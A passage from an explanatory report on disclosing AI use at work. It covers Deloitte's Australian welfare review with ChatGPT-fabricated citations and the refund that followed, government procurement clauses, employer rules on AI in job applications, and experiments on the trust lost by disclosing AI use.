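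The FRC says in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that its guidance was not a response to deficiencies it had found, so the guidance is not evidence that AI has damaged audits.

The effects on insurance are also still only predicted. *AI accountability in professional services* (McArdle and Benz, 2026) suggests that insurers may ask whether a firm has an AI policy, approves its tools, trains its staff, checks outputs and keeps an audit trail. McArdle and Benz think firms that can document this may be easier to insure, and that informal use of AI may cause trouble when someone makes a claim. They give no figures for premiums or claims, so it is too early to say whether insurers reward surveyors for keeping the records that RICS requires.

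## Consultants' and official reports with invented sources

A surveyor or an engineer answers for her work in her own name, but a consultancy's report to a government usually carries only the firm's name, and an official report only the department's. Readers rely on such reports much as a bank relies on a valuation, but they often cannot tell who, if anyone, agreed to check them. A firm can at least refund a client more easily than one employee could.

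### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare, and give independent advice on whether it was working as intended. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report on 4 July.

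Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in Deloitte's report. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of questions in August. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. Further emails from the department show that the newspaper then found an invented quotation. Deloitte had attributed it to a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelled, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

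Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance, which oversees government contracts. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for two "publishing related tasks": to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format" the citations in line with a style guide. Staff reviewed the results, corrected some errors and missed others.

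A model asked to complete a citation may invent whatever is missing, though most people would regard the task as polishing. The Civil Justice Council's first proposal for English courts exempted formatting from disclosure, and a similar exemption would have let Deloitte leave its use of AI on citations undisclosed. Two footnotes in Deloitte's report also contained web addresses that ran on into repeated fragments followed by "+2" or "+10", which look like the labels ChatGPT puts on its sources.

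### The refund, the reissue and the apology

Deloitte's first explanation did not mention AI. On 22 August it proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and assured the employment department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. In its September letter it claimed to have told the department what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had "at no point" told it that AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct the record.

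She also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because the payment depended on a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had admitted that its staff broke its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte refunded the money, about 22% of the original fee. Because the sum was the last instalment, it is a poor guide to how serious the department thought the errors were.

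The department published a new version on 3 October. Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) reports that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. The covering letter lists an addition to the methodology recording the "agreed use" of AI in the technical work, but none about the tools that had completed the citations. Readers could easily have taken the disclosed use, which the client had approved, for the only one. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

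Senators questioned officials about the case in October. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, got them to disclose the size of the refund, which her party called "measly". According to the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the finance department had learned of the errors from the media, and it called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" but would not call it unethical. Murray Watt, the responsible minister, agreed with the head of the employment department that Deloitte should apologise.

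Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter on 14 October. Joanne Gorton, the firm's chief executive in Australia, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had written that staff reviewed the AI output in accordance with its policies. Gorton added that the firm was taking appropriate action internally, but she did not say who had been responsible for checking the report. The firm took the blame, whereas a lawyer who files invented cases can personally lose her licence.

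### Why the consequences differ

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian provincial government on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers.

Two of Deloitte's main rivals have had similar problems with reports they published themselves. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, writes that KPMG withdrew a 45-citation report on AI agents after GPTZero, which sells an AI-text detector, found fabrications and mangled references in it. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports similar findings about several PwC publications from 2024 to 2026.

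A more serious case emerged in the United States around the start of September 2026. According to *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026), a federal judge found that the US health department had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. *RFK Jr.'s "Gold-standard Science" Runs Into Another AI Citation Scandal* (Kyrylenko, 2026) treats the episode as another embarrassment for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

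These outcomes seem to have depended more on who had a claim against the organisation than on how many references were invented. The Australian department had a contract and an instalment tied to quality, so it could ask for money back. KPMG seems to have had no client for its report, so it had nobody to refund and could take the report down. When the law requires a policy to rest on evidence, a judge reviewing the policy can ask whether that evidence exists.

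Concealment probably matters too, as it did for the Toronto lawyer who blamed an imaginary employee. Rishniw cited Deloitte's silence about AI as one reason she wanted the money back, although it did not increase the refund. There are only a few cases, and the organisations differ in many ways, so any explanation is tentative.

Australia also had a heavier penalty available, which was suspension from the Department of Finance's panel of approved consultants. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) records that in August 2024 the department suspended the research firm McNair yellowSquares for about a year. As far as the briefing shows, the case did not involve AI. An independent report blamed the incidents that led to the suspension on an employee who had acted outside company policy. McNair dismissed the employee, and its managing director resigned. Deloitte had won its contract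 through the same panel, and in December 2025 the department was still reviewing Deloitte's place as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Parliament might not learn of a similar case from the regular reports it receives. Twice a year, the finance minister gives the Senate a list of consultancy contracts that shows any reported breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The list covers only contracts worth A$2 million or more, so a review costing A$440,000 would not appear on it.

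### When findings can survive their references

Deloitte has maintained since August 2025 that the errors do not affect its findings. Its reissued *Statement of Assurance* (2025) includes a notice that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings, and the employment department agreed that the substance was intact.

This reply is fair for much of the report. Deloitte analysed the system's code and interviewed the department's technical, policy and assurance staff, and what it learned that way does not depend on academic sources. There were other reasons to worry about the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* presents a separate investigation into whether agencies had cancelled payments lawfully. People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026* reports that the government had paused key parts of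 the system over concerns about unlawful cancellations, and planned to restore the system in stages from 26 October 2026.

The reply is much weaker where a reference was the only support for a statement. The invented quotation said that the burden rests on officials to be satisfied, on the evidence, that a person owes a debt. That may well be legally correct, but nobody could confirm it by examining the code, so readers had to rely on the authority of a judge who had not written it. The quotation also appeared in the body of the report, so Deloitte was wrong to say that the errors were confined to footnotes and references. Deloitte later rewrote the passage.

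References can also be evidence of the work a consultant claims to have done. The original statement, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, listed a "review of academic literature" among its methods and gave one of the invented books as an example. A client who discovers this has good reason to ask how much of the literature the consultants read.

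Deloitte's corrections raise the same question. Six footnotes in the final report had cited one of the non-existent books attributed to Burton Crawford, at pages ranging from 45 to 125. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter of a real book she co-wrote, without page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one on the office of the information commissioner.

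The team may have relied on these sources all along, in which case the corrections restored what the AI had garbled. Or somebody may have looked for suitable sources after the newspaper called, in which case the report's statements were never based on them. The "complete source list" that the team gave the AI would show which explanation is right, and without it the department has only Deloitte's account to rely on.

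One test is to remove the reference and see what reason is left to believe the sentence. The findings about the code are still supported by the analysis itself, but the American teen pregnancy policy may have no other support. Crosscheck notes that the fabrications appeared where the law required evidence and none was available. An agency in that position can't defend its policy by calling the citations a formatting problem, because it needed real studies to adopt the policy.

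### What governments now ask of consultants

Australia had suitable contract terms before it received Deloitte's faulty report. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327* describes optional model clauses for services in which a consultant may use AI to prepare reports. The clauses were published on 17 March 2025, after the department had hired Deloitte but nearly three months before the two sides amended the contract in June.

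After the scandal, the government adopted firmer rules. Oberon Review reports that the government's AI plan for the public service promised clauses making consultants fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". The plan also requires firms on the main consultancy panels to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* set deadlines of the end of 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for the wider contract clauses.

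The Department of Finance has since changed the panels' templates. An agency now chooses whether to consent to a supplier's use of AI. If it consents, the supplier must use only the systems the agency approves, check their output and keep detailed records. The table compares these terms with those in three other documents: the California Department of General Services' *Evaluation of Bids/Offers, Contract Award, and GenAI Disclosure* (2025), the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the UK government's *PPN 017*.

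| Government | What a supplier must disclose | Would it have covered Deloitte's citation tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, consultancy panels | Which AI systems it plans to use, how and to what extent | Yes |
| California | Generative AI used "to complete all or a portion of a Deliverable that materially impacts" the system, the state's risk or the contract | Doubtful, because a firm could call formatting immaterial |
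| Massachusetts | Any use of AI in its products or services | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the buyer asks, since the guidance only suggests that buyers may want a declaration | Only if the buyer had asked |

California's wording resembles the "material impact" test for surveyors and has the same weakness, because the firm decides what is material before anyone knows whether the AI has made a mistake. Massachusetts avoids this, but a duty to disclose "any use" would cover the office software that nearly every consultant uses, and officials would soon stop reading the disclosures.

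The Australian terms are better, mainly because they require records. These would probably have preserved the source list and the prompts, so the department could have seen how the invented books got into the report. The duty to declare AI use would have helped less, because Deloitte's own policy already required staff to tell the client, and they did not. A duty to check the output also depends on how well it is done, and Deloitte's staff had checked without removing the invented books.

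A simpler clause would have the consultant promise that her sources exist and that she has cited them accurately, as Florida's lawyers must. The promise would apply whether or not she considered formatting a use of AI.

The buyer can also check. On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, a department official sent the firm a list of broken links in the draft footnotes and described them as formatting issues. After the newspaper's questions, officials went through every footnote. Their spreadsheet has about 140 entries for the final report, and for 21 of them, or 15%, the officials could not find the source or recorded that it did not exist. If an official had looked up ten entries at random before paying, the probability of meeting at least one of these would have been about

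1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

and with 20 entries it would have been about 96%. Some of the 21 sources may exist somewhere, but an official who could not find one would at least have had a reason to ask. Looking up ten sources takes perhaps an hour and does not depend on the supplier admitting anything.

Checks like this can miss errors. The officials flagged the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but passed the same mistake in two others. They also marked as accurate one of the footnotes with "+2" in its web address. A search can show that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim it is cited for. Deloitte cited Carney in support of a recommendation to build the welfare system from flexible modules, and the newspaper objected that the article argued against what it called "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic". An official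 would have had to read the article to decide who was right.

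## Employers: job applications, managers' messages and the cost of disclosing

Many people, like Deloitte's consultants, don't disclose that they used AI in what they sign at work. Employers encounter this both as readers, when recruiters read applications from strangers, and as writers, when managers sign messages and appraisals that staff need to be able to trust.

### How Anthropic changed its rule for applicants

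A job application is partly a statement of what the applicant has done. Its written answers also imply that she wrote them herself, because they are meant to show how she thinks and why she wants the job. By February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, required applicants to agree not to use AI on these answers. 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* quotes the request to "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". The same form encouraged people to use AI once they had the job.

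That May, Fortune (2025) described the form. Candidates ticked "Yes" or "No" to the AI policy, then answered "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words. A spokesperson said the company wanted to assess "people's genuine interest and motivations".

That is a good reason for this question, because a chatbot can write a warm, specific answer for anyone, including someone who has applied to 60 companies that week, so a recruiter learns little about the applicant from reading it. But, as with every non-use declaration, the recruiter could not reliably tell who had kept the promise.

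In Fortune's account of 2024 data from CV Genius, about 80% of hiring managers disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters. Around 74% said they could spot AI in an application, though this measures their confidence rather than their accuracy. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, conclude that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is now widespread.

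Fortune reported that Anthropic had backtracked on the ban by July 2025. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), still in place a year later, tells applicants to write the first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says so.

Anthropic encourages job applicants to use Claude to help quantify the impact of their work, which can make an application more informative or less accurate. Suppose a candidate has written "I led our team's migration to a new platform" and asks Claude for this help. If Claude suggests that she look up the cost of the old platform, her application becomes more informative. If it offers "cut costs by 30%" as a model sentence and she leaves the figure in because it sounds about right, she has made a false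 claim. Anthropic's rule against using Claude to create experiences covers this, but she may not notice the mistake, just as a referee editing a chatbot's draft may not.

The relaxed rule is no easier to enforce than the ban, because applicants do not have to keep their first draft or list what Claude changed. But honest applicants can follow it without giving up help that their rivals use, and Anthropic can still watch candidates think for themselves in the interview.

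### What public employers ask applicants to certify

Britain's Civil Service accepts rather more help from AI. Civil Service Careers' *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* suggests that applicants list examples from their own experience and ask AI to arrange them in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). They may not use AI to inflate or invent experience, or copy generic AI answers into the form. Before submitting the form, they confirm that the information is true and accurate.

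This is close to a responsibility rule, because the applicant vouches for the facts, not the wording. The Office of Rail and Road, a regulator that refers applicants to the same guide, adds the condition that they give real examples "expressed in your own words". An applicant who gave a chatbot ten bullet points and got back four paragraphs could truthfully confirm the facts but would probably breach the regulator's condition. UCAS, by contrast, makes university applicants declare that the text itself did not come from AI.

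The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* is stricter. The commission selects judges for courts in England and Wales. Candidates must write their own examples, but may then use AI to improve the grammar, clarity and structure, or to check for gaps.

The US government asks the most of applicants. Under June 2025 guidance from its personnel office, the OPM, applicants for many federal jobs see four essay questions, each with a 200-word limit. Those who answer must certify that they used their own words and had no help from AI or a consultant. Including consultants makes the rule fairer, since wealthier applicants could otherwise buy the help that the rule denies to others. OPM (2026) later clarified that agencies must include the questions for most professional grades. In September 2026, after a court order, it replaced the question about the applicant's favourite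 executive order. Wagner (2026), in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*, treats that as a dispute over politics, not AI.

| Employer | AI help it accepts with written answers | What the applicant certifies or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | None | Agrees not to use AI |
| Anthropic, since July 2025 | Refining the applicant's own first draft | Anthropic expects her to be open in following the guidance |
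| UK Civil Service | Structuring, clarifying and checking her own examples | Confirms that the information is true and accurate, and risks rejection for misuse |
| Judicial Appointments Commission | Improving examples she has already written | Risks disqualification from this and future selections, and referral to her professional regulator |
| US federal agencies | None in the essays | Certifies her own words, with no AI or consultant |

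The American certificate is the strictest, although it covers essays that should count least. Nobody scores them, and agencies may not reject an applicant for leaving them blank. But the hiring manager and the agency's leadership read them, so an applicant may doubt that a blank answer is harmless. If, to be safe, she submits an essay that a chatbot has tidied, the certificate she signs is false, even though the essay was optional.

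### Messages from managers and minutes for boards

Employers have published far less about the text they send. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida surveyed 1,100 professionals to study how employees react when a manager writes with AI. They compared low, medium and high levels of AI help, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. Asianet Newsable reports that the test messages were congratulations and that the help ranged from light grammar edits to text that AI had mostly written.

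Respondents found AI-assisted messages professional, but they trusted the manager less once the AI help reached a medium level. According to Asianet Newsable, only 40% to 52% still saw the manager as sincere when AI use was heavy. Carrier Management (2025) calls this a "perception gap" that can lead employees to question a manager's integrity and ability to lead.

Congratulations, like Vanderbilt's condolences, matter mainly as a sign that the sender took some trouble, so they are a hard test for AI. A manager may lose nothing by having a chatbot write the holiday rota.

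Coman told CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that people rate their own use of AI much the same whether it is light or heavy, but become more sceptical as a supervisor's use increases. A manager who judges her use of AI by her own reaction will therefore underestimate how sceptical her staff would be.

A preregistered experiment from 2026 suggests that moderate AI help with an ordinary work email does little harm to how trustworthy the sender seems. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed each of 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, and told them either that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left it entirely to AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the email version rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.53 without AI, 5.38 with AI's help and 4.11 when AI had done everything. The difference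 between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but with about 90 to 100 people in each group, the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 0.4 points. On social media, the same moderate help lowered JT's rating by 0.8 points.

The two studies are consistent if readers judge AI use by the purpose of the message. An opinion on remote work can still be JT's after AI has improved the wording, as one participant said. It is harder to believe that a manager is pleased by a colleague's success when AI has supplied the words.

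AI use in board papers raises concerns about accuracy more than sincerity. The Chartered Governance Institute's *New research* (2025) covers people who prepare these papers, such as company secretaries. In two member surveys from 2024, with more than 600 responses, 74% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated content in corporate reporting. Members already used AI for minutes, risk analysis and reporting, but many organisations had no clear policy. The institute's policy director, Peter Swabey, said use was often informal and "without oversight". The surveys are two years old, so they describe an early stage of AI use, and some members may have answered both.

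Minutes show why a policy is worth having. In the UK, minutes signed by the chair are evidence of what happened at the meeting. A director might say, "I'll go along with the loan, but I'm uneasy about the security," and the AI draft might read "The board approved the loan." If the borrower defaults, she will want the record to show her doubts. AI scribes' notes have similar omissions, but minutes have a better safeguard because everyone who attended can read the draft before the chair signs it. The institute's members could strengthen this safeguard by sending round the draft within a day or two, while directors still remember what they said.

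No employer appears to have published a comparably specific rule for appraisals or for references to a future employer, though some may have internal ones. Those documents need a rule at least as much as applications do. A manager who gives an AI the note "sometimes late, good with clients" and signs a page about "persistent punctuality concerns" may have started a disciplinary file without meaning to. The medical colleges advise referees to use AI only to express an assessment they have already formed, and that advice would suit appraisals well.

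### What people lose by disclosing

Nearly every disclosure rule relies on signers to admit something that may count against them. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, presents 13 experiments that measured how much trust people lose by disclosing AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and gives some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The experiments also covered a job applicant who admitted using AI for a cover letter.

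People who disclose AI use might lose trust merely because they delegated work. The grading experiment controlled for this by including a professor who had used a teaching assistant, as Glessmer (2025) notes. Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, and trust still fell. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among readers who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell.

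In these experiments, people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. The two researchers conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), republished by the University of Arizona, that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely discovery is.

In a newer paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse where the managing director had dismissed a colleague by letter. Half saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group, about 15% lower than the 2.81 in the second. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the sample was small, and the 95% range runs from about 0.04 to 0.82 points. A supplementary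 experiment reproduced the pattern. Participants who saw that he had used ChatGPT thought his methods less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. The researchers think these perceptions explain how disclosure reduces trust.

If the penalty comes from AI use seeming unusual, it should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. The best test so far is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the engineer saw that the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior.

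Disclosed AI use barely changed reviewers' ratings of the author's competence (−0.03 standardised units, with a 95% range from −0.13 to +0.06). A senior title raised the rating by 0.18 for identical code, so the reviewers could be biased. Nearly 98% of them used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of engineers had adopted the AI tool. Reviewers in that study rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, but almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the tool.

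Some of Microsoft's reviewers may have missed the disclosure, which sat in a short note beside the code. Comments mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews when the note disclosed its use and in 7 of 236 when it did not, so at least some reviewers saw the disclosure. A larger doubt is whether the result applies outside software. Reviewers can check code directly, as judges can look up the cases in a brief, but readers of a personal message cannot check whether the sender meant it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people persistently marked down creative writing when they believed AI had written it or helped, and that several attempts to soften the effect failed. Familiarity with AI may therefore remove the penalty for work readers can test long before it does so for writing they value as personal.

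### When staying silent pays

Whether a signer gains by staying silent depends on the cost of disclosing, D, the cost of being found out, E, and the probability of being found out, q. Silence is the cheaper choice on average when

q · E < D, or q < D / E

Suppose a manager starts with 100 points of trust among her staff. She loses 10 points if she discloses that AI drafts her messages and 40 if someone else exposes it. These numbers are invented for illustration. On average, she loses less trust by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 25% (10/40), and less by disclosing if it is higher. Staying silent loses her an average of 2 points at a 5% chance of exposure and 20 points at a 50% chance, compared with 10 for disclosing.

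Her chance of discovery grows with the number of messages. If each has a 2% chance of giving her away, one message is safe enough, but over 50 messages the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A manager who doesn't disclose her AI use now loses about 25 points on average. If her staff would have marked her down once for disclosing it and then got used to it, she should have told them at the start. Someone who signs a single document for a stranger has much less reason to disclose, which may help explain why so few researchers report AI use in their journal articles.

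A job applicant has little reason to admit using a chatbot when the employer bans it. She can expect a rejection if she discloses it and the same rejection if a recruiter finds out, so she does better to stay silent unless discovery is certain. The Judicial Appointments Commission makes silence riskier by adding a lasting penalty for discovery, since a barrister could lose much more than the post she applied for. Anthropic took a different approach and allowed applicants to polish their answers with Claude, so those who use it within the rules no longer have anything to hide.

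Schilke and Reimann argue that compulsory disclosure needs robust enforcement, because otherwise only the people who comply carry the penalty. Their 2025 article mentions AI detectors as a way to enforce it. Detectors would raise the chance of discovery, but least for the mixed human and AI text that most of these rules concern, and a false alarm would make someone with nothing to disclose face the consequences of exposure. Records such as the police drafts retained in California raise the chance of discovery for people who used AI without casting suspicion on those who did not, but few employers would want to store every draft of every email.

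Lowering D may be more practical. If D fell to zero, as the Microsoft result suggests it can for code, any chance of exposure would make honesty the better choice. An employer could work towards that by having senior managers, who risk less than new recruits, disclose their use first. Readers might then learn as little from routine disclosures as they do from those at ICLR.

The calculation also assumes that people weigh the risk, but many do not seem to. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance workers, found that 16 (39%) disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and three would not disclose it at all. Most thought AI too common to mention or found it awkward to bring up, rather than fearing the client's reaction. Many would probably answer truthfully if a client asked.

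Clients and colleagues might do better to ask what the person checked. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), one worker did not mind colleagues using AI but wanted them to say "what & how much you validated". Others saw no need for an explanation. A manager who receives a report with the note "I checked the sales figures against the ledger but not the market estimates" knows to read the market estimates carefully, whatever software wrote the report. Such a note may not prevent the loss of trust that comes with disclosing AI use, since strangers in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted people less even when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the output. Colleagues who can check the ledger themselves may be more forgiving, but nobody seems to have tested this.
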